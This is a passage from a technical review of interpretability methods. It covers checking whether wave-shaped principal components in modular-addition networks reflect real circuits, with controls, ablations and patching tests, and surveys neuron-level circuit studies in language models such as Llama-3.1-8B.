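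Nothing guarantees a good factorisation, though. Rotating the three directions together by any angle within the plane gives an equally exact result, and *An NMF-Based Building Block for Interpretable Neural Networks With Continual Learning* (2023) notes that such factorisations are not unique in general. The problem is worse with five frequencies, because eleven suitably chosen directions can reach every point of a ten-dimensional space with nonnegative amounts, and each direction may mix all five frequencies. Penalising the amounts narrows the range of possible factorisations, but a strong penalty with many features produces one feature per sum again.

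The analyst also has to choose the number of features in advance and should repeat the fit from several starting points. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that semi-nonnegative factorisation can compete with sparse autoencoders in small evaluations, but that there are few large comparisons.

### Choosing a method

The remedies that take the least work are often enough for modular addition. For an unfamiliar layer, the choice of remedy depends on how PCA has failed and what the analyst already knows.

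| symptom | method | cost |
|---|---|---|
| The largest components have almost no variance left after averaging over pairs with the same sum | PCA on the averages, or on the layer's contribution to the logits | Almost none, but the analyst must know the relevant variable or outputs |
| Large components have little effect on later, nonlinear layers | Local Interaction Basis | Gradients between layers; about 24 GPU-hours for GPT-2 Small |
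| There are too few inputs to train a dictionary, and PCA finds little | Empirical tangent kernel | About 2k kernel products for k patterns; no directions in the hidden vector |
| Several components have similar variances, or stable components mix frequencies | Independent component analysis | Whitening and an iterative fit, which may not settle |
| The analyst has a precise hypothesis about one variable | Distributed alignment search | One search per hypothesis, with controls for inactive paths |
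| The layer seems to have more features than neurons, each rarely active | Sparse autoencoder | Up to billions of tokens per dictionary; may split waves into single values |
| The hidden neurons matter less than the map from input to output | Transcoder | Training a substitute layer, then checking that it works like the original |
| Features seem to add up from groups of neurons without cancelling | Semi-nonnegative factorisation | Repeated fits with a chosen number of features; no unique answer |

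## Checking that the recovered directions are used

A principal component with nearly all its power at one frequency can mislead an analyst in two ways. First, the wave may come from the inputs or from PCA itself, in which case it would also appear in a network without an addition circuit. Comparing the network with suitable controls helps to detect this. Second, training may have produced the wave, but nothing later in the network depends on it. Finding out whether the network uses the direction requires intervening in the network.

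### Why waves can appear without a circuit

Take n items arranged in a cycle, such as the 12 months, and let h(x) be the hidden vector for item x after subtracting the mean. Suppose that the similarity of two hidden vectors depends only on the distance between their items around the cycle:

h(x) · h(y) = κ(x − y)

The n × n matrix of these dot products is then circulant, which means that each row is the row above it shifted by one place. Now multiply this matrix by the wave cos(wy), where w = 2πk/n. The entry for item x is

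sum over d of κ(d) cos(w(x − d))

= cos(wx) · [sum over d of κ(d) cos(wd)] + sin(wx) · [sum over d of κ(d) sin(wd)]

The last bracket is zero because κ(d) = κ(−d) while the sine changes sign. So cos(wx) is an eigenvector, and the same steps show that sin(wx) is one too.

If X has one row per item, this matrix is X Xᵀ, and its eigenvectors are, up to length, the projections Xvᵢ onto the principal components. So every component is a pure wave, unless two frequencies have the same variance and PCA mixes them. The proof uses no facts about the network's weights or task.

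For example, suppose a layer has 12 neurons, each of which outputs 1 for three consecutive months and 0 for the other nine. Each neuron has 55% of its variance at frequency 1, so it scores 0.55. The first four principal components are pure waves, so they score 1, and together they hold 85% of the variance. This pattern suggests a hidden circuit, even though the layer does no arithmetic. *The inherent capacity of neurons to learn order relations* uses a similar argument for overlapping responses to an ordered list. The covariance matrix of these responses is nearly circulant if the list is long.

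PCA can produce cosine curves even when the items do not form a cycle. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) shows that the k-th principal component of a random walk with n steps follows cos(πkt/n) at step t. A simulation with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched this formula.

A layer that computes nothing can still have components with high Fourier concentrations and high explained variance. Suppose a layer's hidden vector takes one random step each time the input number rises by one, from 0 to 112. Its first six components would have Fourier concentrations of about 0.72, 1, 0.53, 1, 0.48 and 1, averaging 0.79, and its first ten would hold about 94% of the variance. In Smithline and Mascioli's dense layers, the first six average 0.72 (if their published scale ends at 0.5) and the first ten hold 85.8%.

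Neuroscientists have run into the same problem in recordings of brain activity. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss Shinn's result on "phantom oscillations". PCA returns oscillating components for signals that are merely smooth in time or space, and for brief signals that are shifted in time relative to one another. Very different datasets can therefore have similar components. They add that a related method for finding rotating activity has found rotations where there were none.

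### Ordered inputs and arbitrary tokens

The problem is most serious for inputs with a natural order, such as dates, positions in a text or points on a map. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, traced the problem to the statistics of written language. How often two months occur near each other in text depends mainly on the time between them. So word embedding models, which learn a vector for each word from such counts alone, arrange the months in a circle. Years, which do not repeat in a cycle, form a rippled curve. Large language models represent months and years in similar shapes.

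The circle can remain even when every sentence that mentions two months is removed. Karkada and colleagues attribute this to the many other words whose frequency varies with the season, which still indicate where each month belongs on the circle.

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, repeated the analysis on 17 million tokens of Wikipedia. The first four components of the month embeddings matched the predicted waves with a cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 with shuffled month labels. They also extended the theory to other symmetries. In Bach's chorales, for instance, transposing or inverting all the chords leaves the co-occurrence statistics roughly unchanged. The arrangement predicted from this symmetry matched the chord embeddings with a similarity of 0.98.

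So a circle of months in a language model is not evidence of a circuit that adds months. The model may still use the circle, wherever it came from. Karkada and colleagues cite work suggesting that it could help with questions such as which month comes five months after November.

Modular addition is less prone to this problem because its tokens are arbitrary labels. Before training, each number has a random vector, and the vector for 17 is no more similar to the vector for 18 than to the one for 90. All frequencies then have the same expected variance, so PCA does not favor waves.

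The argument also applies after training, because the task itself has the symmetry. Adding 1 to a always adds 1 to the answer, so the similarity between two sums may come to depend only on their difference, whether or not the network computes with waves. The frequencies can help distinguish these cases, because smooth similarity produces the lowest frequencies first, with variances that fall gradually. The key frequencies in the networks of Nanda and colleagues were scattered and changed from run to run, which is hard to explain by smoothness.

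### Choosing the controls

Random rotations are useless as a control for principal components, although they can show whether neurons align with features. If the analyst rotates the activations and runs PCA again, the components rotate too, so their projections and scores stay the same.

Shuffling the order of the 113 sums before computing the Fourier transform is better, because it lowers the score of a pure wave to about the level of noise. But shuffling also destroys smoothness, so the random walk above would easily pass this test. Storan and colleagues report 0.35 for shuffled labels. This shows that the months follow the predicted order, which is all they use it for, but it would not be a suitable control for a claim about computation.

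Other networks make better controls. Untrained networks are a useful baseline, as they are for neuron scores. A network that has memorised its training pairs without learning to add shows what training produces without an addition circuit. The analyst can get such a network by stopping training before it groks, weakening weight decay, or shuffling the answers in the training data so that there is no rule to learn.

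Mehendale and Chopra used several of these controls and found that a common measure gave false positives. They tracked how concentrated the Fourier spectrum of the weights was, and counted a rise of three standard deviations above its early level as a signal. The signal appeared in nearly all transformers that grokked, but also in all seven that never did and in all five simpler networks trained on permuted answers. A rise in this measure is therefore no evidence that a network is learning to add, though its final level may still differ between networks that grok and those that don't.

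They also compared the directions that attention writes to with the directions that the feed-forward layer reads from. The overlap was 0.92, against 0.25 for random subspaces, but it was just as high in the transformers that never grokked. Without that control, an analyst could easily have mistaken the overlap for coordination learned for the task and counted it as part of the circuit.

In *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) varied the share of permuted answers. They measured loops in the embeddings by connecting points at increasing distances and recording how long each loop lasted before it filled in. With up to 10% of the answers permuted, their transformers still learned to add, and the correlation between test accuracy and the lifetime of the longest-lasting loop was 0.69 to 0.80. With 20% permuted, the transformers no longer generalised and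 the correlation was 0.08.

That drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because nothing can correlate strongly with an accuracy that hardly changes. The loops also became less pronounced as the share of permuted answers increased, which is a more useful finding. Together with Mehendale and Chopra's results, this suggests that some measures of cyclic structure are much more specific to generalisation than others, so each measure needs its own controls.

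Two of Smithline and Mascioli's dense networks had not grokked and could serve as a small control of this kind. Scoring them separately would show whether wave-shaped components appear only in networks that can add.

Analysts also make many choices, such as the number of components, the threshold for a clean wave and whether to average before PCA. If they choose while looking at the results, their choices may fit quirks of a few networks. Mehendale and Chopra guarded against this by defining their measure of timing on 15 training seeds and applying it to 15 new ones. On average, compression was fastest 964 steps after grokking in the first group and 850 steps after it in the second. The same approach would work for PCA, although the key frequencies should differ between seeds.

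### Removing a subspace and keeping only it

To find out whether the network uses a set of directions, the analyst changes the hidden vector and observes the answers. Let the columns of V be the chosen directions, which are perpendicular and of length 1, and let m be the mean hidden vector. There are two basic interventions:

removal: h_new = h − V Vᵀ(h − m)

isolation: h_new = m + V Vᵀ(h − m)

Removal replaces the activity along the chosen directions with its average, and isolation does the same to all the other directions. Using the average rather than zero preserves the large constant part of a ReLU layer's activity, which later computation may rely on.

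If removing the subspace destroys the network's accuracy, the network depends on something in it. If isolating the subspace preserves accuracy, the subspace contains enough for the task. The two tests can disagree. If a network had two copies of a circuit, it would stay accurate when either one was removed, and each copy would pass the isolation test. The plane of a single frequency may fail the isolation test even though the network depends on it, because several frequencies have to work together.

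Nanda and colleagues provide the model to follow. They ran both tests on the ten directions that the output map reads, along with two related tests on frequencies:

| intervention | loss |
|---|---|
| none | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| keep only the ten directions | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| remove the ten directions | 5.27 |
| keep only the neurons' waves in a + b at the key frequencies | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| remove everything except the key frequencies from the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

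Guessing evenly among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73, so the network without its ten directions did worse than guessing. The improvements in the other rows show that the discarded activity contributed nothing useful, but they have little practical importance, since a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ already means the correct answer has a probability of about 0.9999998.

The researchers also removed each of the 56 frequencies from the logits separately. Removing any of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly, and removing any other did not raise it. Removing the other frequencies is a good control because it applies the same operation to frequencies that should be irrelevant if the explanation is correct.

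Removing the ten directions was bound to destroy the logits, because Nanda and colleagues took them from the output map, which depends on almost nothing else. The result is therefore less surprising than it looks. PCA chooses directions by variance, without regard to the output, so removing principal components could easily have little effect on the logits. Bushnaq and colleagues found components with no effect on later layers, and Smithline and Mascioli did not test their components by ablation.

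The result can also depend on how many components are kept. Mehendale and Chopra's transformers, which add a and b modulo 97, needed about 17 principal components of the hidden activations to keep 99% of test accuracy. Their embeddings used only about four frequencies, which require eight directions for waves in a + b. The higher count may be because each frequency also has two components with larger variance that carry waves in a and b, for a total of 16. If so, an analyst who kept only the first ten components would lose part of the circuit and might wrongly conclude that the components are irrelevant.

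The tests are worth running separately on training pairs and on new ones. Mehendale and Chopra removed the key frequencies from the logits at different stages of training. About 3,000 steps before grokking, when test accuracy was only 16%, removing them raised the loss on the training pairs to 4.8, about the level of guessing. So the networks relied on these frequencies well before they could add new pairs reliably.

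### Random subspaces with the same variance

Removing any large part of the hidden vector is likely to do damage, so the analyst has to compare the chosen subspace with a control, usually a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. Mehendale and Chopra used this control for weight matrices. Keeping the leading directions preserved at least 99.26% of test accuracy, while keeping random subspaces of the same size preserved at most 22.7%.

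This comparison favours the leading directions because they carry more of the variance. Ten random directions in a space of 512 hold on average 2% of it, so removing them hardly disturbs the network, and keeping only them discards almost all of the variance. It would take about 440 random directions to match the 85.8% that ten components hold in Smithline and Mascioli's dense layers.

In their GLU, ten components hold practically all the variance, so no other ten-dimensional subspace can hold as much. The analyst can instead test one frequency at a time by removing the two components that share it, then removing random planes from the same ten-dimensional subspace that hold about as much variance as that pair.

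Removing the two components may lower accuracy about as much as removing a random plane, because the random planes also contain parts of the circuit. If the two components carry only frequency 14, removing them should eliminate that frequency from the logits and leave the others unchanged, whereas removing a random plane should weaken all of them. Checking the logits is therefore a more specific test than measuring accuracy, and it also reveals whether PCA has mixed frequencies.

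### Testing a rotation by transplanting activations

Another experiment by Mehendale and Chopra tests a rotation almost directly. They took two separately trained networks with squared activations and fitted the rotation that best aligns the first network's hidden activations with the second's. Applying the second network's output weights to the rotated activations gave the right answer 95.8% of the time, compared with 1.0% without the rotation. The same procedure failed when the activations came from a random network, a network trained on permuted answers or a network trained on multiplication.

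The successful transplant is strong evidence that the networks have the same representation in different orientations. However, a rotation cannot change a frequency, and the transplant worked because these networks use nearly all 48 frequencies. A transplant between a dense layer and a gated layer that had learned different key frequencies would fail even if both used the same algorithm. A fair test of Smithline and Mascioli's rotation claim would need two networks that share their frequencies.

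### What a linear probe can show

A linear probe is easier to run than an ablation, but its success shows only that information is present in the activations. The probe learns its own weights, so it can succeed even if the network does not use that information.

A probe can succeed even on an untrained modular addition network. Each of the 113 numbers has a random vector with 128 entries. Because there are fewer vectors than entries, the vectors are almost certainly linearly independent, so a weighted sum of the entries can reproduce any list of 113 values exactly, including the waves at all 56 frequencies. The probe would fail on numbers left out of its training data, so the analyst should hold out every pair containing certain numbers rather than individual pairs.

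A probe that passes this stricter test has found learned structure, but the network still may not use it. The embedding of Nanda and colleagues' main network contained six frequencies of notable size, but only five appeared to matter later in the network. A probe should find the sixth as easily as the rest. Karkada and colleagues also used linear probes to decode the year from word embeddings, although the embedding model had only learned which words occur together.

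### Directions with little variance

A small component may be essential and a large one irrelevant, because a direction's effect on the output depends on both how much the activations vary along it and the size of its outgoing weight. For example, one direction might have a standard deviation of 10 and an outgoing weight of 0.01, while another has a standard deviation of 0.1 and an outgoing weight of 10. The second holds only 0.01% of the variance but moves the output ten times as much as the first. Weight decay discourages imbalances this extreme, but milder ones can still occur.

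A subspace that explains 99% of the variance may therefore still leave out components that the model's output depends on. Isolation tests this directly because it removes everything outside the subspace, including those small components.

Adding noise to a direction is a poor substitute for removing it. In Mehendale and Chopra's networks with squared activations, adding noise to the first-layer directions that were not needed for test accuracy lowered accuracy to 71%, while adding the same noise to the 65 directions that were needed lowered it only to 92%. Noise creates activity that may never occur on real inputs, so a drop in accuracy shows that the network is sensitive to a direction, but not that it normally uses that direction.

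### When patching activates a dormant direction

Distributed alignment search uses patching, which swaps activity between two inputs. Patching is a more precise test than removal because the analyst can predict the new answer, not just a loss of accuracy. But as the earlier example with two neurons showed, a swap can produce the predicted answer through a path that is inactive on ordinary inputs. This happens when the swapped direction combines a direction that varies but has no effect on the output with a dormant direction, which would affect the output but never varies. Makelov and colleagues drew attention to this illusion in 2023. Removing the combined direction can mislead in the same way, because it also disturbs the dormant direction.

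A principal component with positive variance cannot include a completely dormant direction, meaning one with no variance. If v is a component with variance λ > 0 and C is the covariance matrix, then v = Cv/λ. A direction q with no variance satisfies Cq = 0, so q · v = 0. Distributed alignment search does not rule out dormant directions, because it chooses directions by the effect of the swap.

In practice the boundary between an illusion and a real feature is less sharp. Suppose that the hidden vector varies along a direction d, and the output reads a direction u at an angle θ to it. The table shows how strongly the output responds to a swap of the whole hidden vector and to a swap of the single direction with the largest effect, which lies halfway between d and u:

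| angle θ | whole hidden vector | direction halfway between d and u |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.50 |

At 90 degrees the effect is entirely an illusion. At 60 degrees the network does use the feature, but the patch makes its effect look 50% larger than it is. Many real features have a part that doesn't affect the output, so having such a part isn't enough reason to reject a direction. The better warning sign is a patch that has a larger effect than swapping the whole hidden vector.

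In modular addition, the analyst should make this comparison separately for each frequency in the logits, and should swap the cosine and sine together. At frequency 14, the sum 17 lies at (0.786, 0.619) on the unit circle and the sum 30 lies at (−0.207, −0.978). Swapping only the cosine gives (−0.207, 0.619), which is 0.65 from the centre instead of 1, so it doesn't correspond to any sum.

### Checklist

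| check | result that supports a circuit | what a failure would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the variance left after averaging over pairs with the same sum | A substantial share remains | The score describes a small remainder, and the component mostly follows something other than a + b |
| Score untrained networks with the same architecture | Much lower scores | The inputs, the architecture or the scoring method produces the waves |
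| Score networks that memorised their data or learned permuted answers | No comparable components | Training produces the waves even without an addition circuit |
| Apply fixed settings to new training seeds | The same pattern, possibly at other frequencies | The settings fit accidents of the first networks, or only some networks learn the circuit |
| Remove the components of one frequency | The logits lose that frequency and the loss rises | The network does not use the components, or has another copy |
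| Keep only the chosen components | Accuracy stays high | The network also needs other directions, perhaps ones with little variance |
| Remove random planes with the same variance | All frequencies in the logits weaken, instead of one | If the effect matches that of the chosen components, PCA has not separated the frequencies |
| Swap one frequency's plane between two inputs | That frequency in the logits moves to the new sum, as it does when the whole hidden vector is swapped | No effect means that the output does not depend on the plane; too large an effect suggests a dormant direction |

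## Neurons and directions in language models

Many current language models have gated feed-forward layers, and in Smithline and Mascioli's small gated networks the average neuron scored only 0.17. If gating had the same effect in a model with billions of weights, inspecting neurons one at a time would miss much of the computation. Recent experiments on language models are more encouraging, but most of them count how many neurons a behaviour depends on, and that number can be small even if each neuron also does several other things.

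### How many neurons a behaviour needs

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 gated feed-forward layers with 14,336 neurons each. Their main task was subject-verb agreement. For example, the model should prefer "like" to "likes" after "The athlete that the managers". They measured this preference, m, as the logit of the right verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. For each of four sentence patterns, they selected neurons using 300 pairs of sentences that differed in grammatical number, then tested the selection on 40 other pairs.

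To select neurons, they estimated each one's effect by multiplying the change in its activation between the two sentences by the gradient of m. Plain gradients are noisy in deep models, so they used RelP, which computes the gradient as if the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the curved part of the gate function were constants. In a gated layer, RelP also halves the gradient that goes to each factor. Without the halving, the attributions to the two factors of a product gu would add up to 2gu, because each factor times the product's derivative with respect to it is gu.

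They then kept the neurons with the highest scores, set all the others to their average activations, and computed

faithfulness = (m_kept − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

where m_full comes from the intact model and m_none from a model with every neuron at its average. Completeness is the same ratio after the reverse operation, which averages the selected neurons and leaves the others intact. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

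About 200 neurons came close to both values, counting a neuron once for each token position where the circuit includes it. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features of the feed-forward outputs were about as sparse. Neuron circuits were still somewhat less sparse than feature circuits when found with integrated gradients, an older attribution method that took ten gradient computations instead of one.

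The choice of axes mattered a great deal. When Arora and colleagues built circuits from the coordinates of the layers' outputs, after W_down, they needed about 100 times as many units as with neurons. The output contains no information that the hidden vector lacks, so the neuron axes must be unusually good ones for this task. (This is not quite a comparison with rotated axes, because W_down also compresses the hidden vector into far fewer numbers.)

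The result rules out a feature spread evenly over whole layers, since 200 neurons would then supply only a tiny part of it, but the feature could still be spread over a hundred neurons. The whole GLU of Smithline and Mascioli has only 340 neurons, so a circuit that looks widely scattered there could still count as sparse in Llama.

A neuron in a sparse circuit may have more than one meaning, because it is selected for its effect on one choice in one kind of sentence and may have unrelated effects in other texts. Arora and colleagues claim only that circuits built from neurons are as sparse and faithful as those built from autoencoder features.

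They found some neurons with a recognisable function. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, their method selected 257 neurons in the chat version of the model. From these they picked out 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, multiplying the activations by a constant changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted the descriptions. Weakening the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. Rescaling a single neuron in layer 23 switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. This is good evidence for those neurons, but the other 234 show that a sparse circuit can still be hard to interpret.

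### How much of a model this covers

Agreement and state capitals are tasks that researchers chose. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched without choosing tasks first. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million passages, recorded the five most influential neurons per layer at the last token, and grouped neurons that appeared together more often than their separate frequencies would predict. On ten million new passages, they set neurons to zero and measured the change in the predicted next word by KL divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions. A group had to pass three tests in some set of layers:

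- removing the group changes the prediction (a divergence of at least 0.7);
- removing all the other neurons, apart from a few that are almost always influential, leaves it nearly the same (at most 0.2);
- removing the group and the others together changes it, so that the layers matter in the first place.

One group of six neurons in six layers makes the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Removing the six gave a median divergence of 4.99. The median was 0.053 when, of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, only the six and four of the always-influential neurons were kept. Removing any one of the six did almost no damage, so an analyst who tested them one at a time would have dismissed them all.

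Groups of up to 128 neurons passed the tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of the new passages, and in at least twelve layers on 3.3%. Even on those passages, the groups explain only the contributions of certain layers. Shilov and colleagues note that the remaining passages may involve computations that are not sparse in neurons, or groups that their search missed.

Removing the six "an" neurons did more damage than removing nearly all the neurons in the same layers, which gave a median divergence of 3.15. Some of the other neurons apparently push against the prediction. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, bases a method for counting components on this kind of cancellation. He writes a token's logit as a sum of contributions from feed-forward neurons and attention channels, and finds that the opposing contributions are typically seven times as large as the net total. A prediction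 depends on 3,000 to 200,000 components when measured against the sum of absolute values, but on dozens when measured against the net total.

The second count is small partly because its 90% threshold is based on the net total, after opposing contributions are subtracted. Suppose the supporting contributions add up to 80 and the opposing ones to 70, for a net total of 10. The largest supporting contributions then need to add up to only 9 to account for "90% of the prediction", which leaves almost nine-tenths of the support uncounted.

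Oskin's intervention is more convincing. In a model the size of GPT-2 Small, keeping a median of about eight components at the final position and setting the others there to zero was enough to produce the same token. Keeping eight random components never produced it in 115 attempts. In twelve models from other developers, the number that sufficed was between 2 and 16. However, the intervention leaves earlier positions unchanged, so attention can still bring in the results of all the computation there.

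The same study gives reasons to doubt that such components are easy to interpret. The weights identified a neuron's eight strongest inputs far better than chance, but did worse than chance further down the list. About three quarters of what drives a neuron fit no category of tokens. In gated models, nearly half of the components behind a prediction had negative activations, so a description that ignores the sign can point to the wrong words.

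Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, asked how many earlier neurons and attention outputs it takes to determine one neuron's input. They ranked these by the variance of their contribution, which is

(alignment with the neuron's input weights)² × (variance of the earlier activation)

and replaced all but the highest-ranked ones with their averages. With only 5% left intact, the result still distinguished active from inactive cases well in most layers, with a score above 0.9 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But 5% is not a small number. In the last layer of GPT-2 Small it comes to about 2,150 inputs per neuron, although few of them are active at any one time.

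When they applied the restriction to every layer at once, the errors accumulated. As they kept fewer inputs, choosing them separately for each neuron eventually no longer did better than keeping the same high-variance inputs for all neurons. This happened between 10% and 5% of inputs kept in the two smaller GPT-2 models, at around 15% in the two larger ones, and between 25% and 15% in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the only gated model they tested. The Qwen result is only weak evidence that gating itself makes dependencies less sparse, because the restriction applied to both weighted sums of each gated neuron.

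Knittel and Pfister compared several ways of ranking inputs but kept the neuron axes throughout. Their results therefore leave open whether rotated axes would need fewer inputs. (The Local Interaction Basis, which does rotate the axes, made interactions in GPT-2 Small only slightly sparser than PCA did, if at all.)

### Whether each neuron has one meaning

The main argument against neurons has been that people and automatic graders find the features of learned dictionaries easier to describe. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) re-examine results of this kind from 2025 in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. Their sorting test measures how easy it is to tell the passages that activate one unit from other passages. Neurons in the gated model Gemma 3 4B did about as well as transcoder features on the strongest activations, but noticeably worse on passages from the whole range of activations.

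Looking only at a neuron's strongest activations can make it seem more specialised than it is. In modular addition, a neuron that combines equally strong cosine waves at frequencies 14 and 35 is most active when the sum is 0, 16 or 97. Someone who saw only those cases would probably think the neuron detects three numbers and miss both frequencies.

Gated neurons also need separate descriptions for positive and negative activations. When the gate's input is large and positive, the gate function barely changes it, so the neuron roughly multiplies its two weighted sums, as in a bilinear layer. This product can be written as a difference of squares, so positive activations are strongest along the sum of the neuron's two input weight vectors, and negative activations are strongest along their difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two features.

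They then compared these features with those of 13 public transcoders. Many transcoder features matched a single neuron in both input and output direction, with cosine similarities above 0.6 or 0.7. In late layers, such features were a minority of the dictionary but typically accounted for around half of all feature activations or more. They were much rarer in early layers.

When the researchers retrained the transcoder from different starting weights, most features without a matching neuron did not reappear. This suggests that those features are products of training the transcoder, but it doesn't prove it, because if the model represents something in a plane, two transcoders can both describe that plane correctly using different directions.

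Dictionaries have a clear advantage over neurons for very specific patterns. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers chose the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected the phrase, then looked at the passage that most strongly activated each of the two. The feature's passage contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases and the neuron's in almost none, even though the neurons had scored highly as detectors. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, the neuron's passage contained the phrase in 20.1% of cases.

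Neurons, however, do better than dictionary features at predicting the model's behaviour. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in a layer, about 50 per token, and trained a linear map to correct the layer's output. This gave predictions closer to the original model's than transcoders did, although the transcoders reconstructed the layer's output more accurately. Neurons may therefore be better for tracing what affects a prediction, while dictionary features may be better for naming fine distinctions.

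### Features that need several directions

Some quantities are not represented by any single neuron or direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) calls a feature with several dimensions reducible if some rotation splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. A circle is irreducible because, under any rotation, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other.

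"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" reports a search of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for multidimensional features that cannot be broken down into simpler ones. The search grouped sparse autoencoder features with similar directions and examined the activations that each group reconstructs. Days of the week and months of the year formed circles in both models, and the years of the 20th century formed one in GPT-2. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th for irreducibility. The circle usually appeared in the second and third principal components, because the first measured how strongly the group was active.

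To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the activation at the day's token to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the other day's entire activation. GPT-2 has the same circles but can't use them to add. It answered 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly, which is about chance.

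In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found a more elaborate shape in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. To predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width, the model must track how many characters the current line already contains. The researchers averaged the activations after an early layer for each count from 1 to 150, then ran PCA on the averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance, and the averages lay along a twisting curve in this six-dimensional space.

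A sparse dictionary describes the same curve with ten features, each active over a range of counts. One responds between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65, so two or three are active at a time, and their strengths indicate where the count falls. Both descriptions are accurate. The dictionary is easier to find without knowing what to look for, but it splits one quantity into several features. The researchers call this splitting a "complexity tax".

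The shape of the curve is weak evidence for a circuit, because Gurnee and colleagues show that its ripples arise whenever neighbouring counts have similar representations and the model has to fit them into few dimensions. Their interventions provide stronger evidence. Removing the subspace raised the loss substantially only where the next token was a line break, and removing a random subspace of the same size did not have this effect. Replacing one count's average activation with another's in only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

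They also found that some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with a similar curve for the line width at a particular offset. Each of these heads responds when the end of the line is a certain distance away, and several heads with different offsets together estimate the number of characters left.

Both studies examined the residual stream, so their circles and curves say little about whether the neurons of a feed-forward layer are orderly.

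### Frequencies in language-model arithmetic

Ordinary addition offers a closer comparison with the small networks. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) applied a Fourier transform over the possible answers to the logits that attention and feed-forward layers contribute during addition. Strong components appeared at periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, where the period is the number of steps in one full cycle. The feed-forward layers also had components with long periods, which indicate the approximate size of the answer.

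A lookup table of last digits would also have these short periods in its spectrum, so they do not by themselves establish that a model adds with waves. Anything that depends only on the last digit of a number repeats every ten numbers, so its spectrum can contain only the periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used distributed alignment search on sums and on questions such as "what month is six months after August?" to locate the computation in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. Just before that layer's feed-forward part, they could swap the month or the number of months separately. Just after it, swapping the month mostly stopped working, but they could swap the answer.

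The layer computes an ordinary sum even when the question is about months. Transplanting the result of "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February", the 14th month counting from January. Transplanting the result of the question about August into a sum made it answer 14. At the position where the model gives its answer, the researchers could not reliably find a circle of months or days until layers 22 to 25, which come after the addition.

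This narrows the conclusion of Engels and colleagues, who call the circles the "fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks. Their interventions changed which day or month the model took as its input, and the circle may well carry that information, but in Llama-3.1-8B the addition happens later and on different waves.

To find the neurons responsible, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's output vector lies in the 16-dimensional subspace that holds the sum. They selected the 28 neurons with an overlap above 0.4, compared with about 0.06 for a random vector. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero reduced it only to 86%, mostly because of errors on pairs of large numbers.

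The 28 neurons fall into separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron's activation repeats with one of these periods as the sum increases, and its output vector lies closest to the plane for the same period. Output vectors from different groups are perpendicular. The selection didn't guarantee this result, because a neuron that mixed several periods could also have had a large overlap with the subspace.

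Single neurons therefore carry the frequencies in this layer, but only a group of neurons represents the sum. The output vectors of the neurons with period 5 point in different directions within one plane. Each neuron's activation scales its vector, and the direction of the combined vector represents the remainder when the sum is divided by 5. Nanda and colleagues' dense network had much the same arrangement, with a group of neurons for each key frequency.

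In questions about months, days and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons read one number through the gate and the other through the up-projection, then multiply the two outputs. In one such neuron, the gate responds to hours divisible by 5, and the up-projection responds when the number to be added leaves a remainder of 1. In plain addition, the gate and up-projection of every neuron each depend on both numbers.

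The account is probably incomplete. To steer the model towards another sum by changing only the waves, the researchers had to amplify them to ten times their normal strength. They also suspect that their threshold excluded some neurons with long periods.

### Why the small network and Llama may differ

Llama's layer 18 is gated, yet its addition circuit lines up with neurons. The conflict with Smithline and Mascioli may be smaller than it seems, because the two studies measured different things:

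| | small GLU network | layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| neurons in the layer | 340 | 14,336 |
| training | addition modulo 113 only | general text |
| neurons examined | all, with equal weight | 28, selected by their output vectors |
| result | low average concentration | one period per selected neuron |
| intervention | removal of the whole layer | removal of the 28 neurons, and of all the others |

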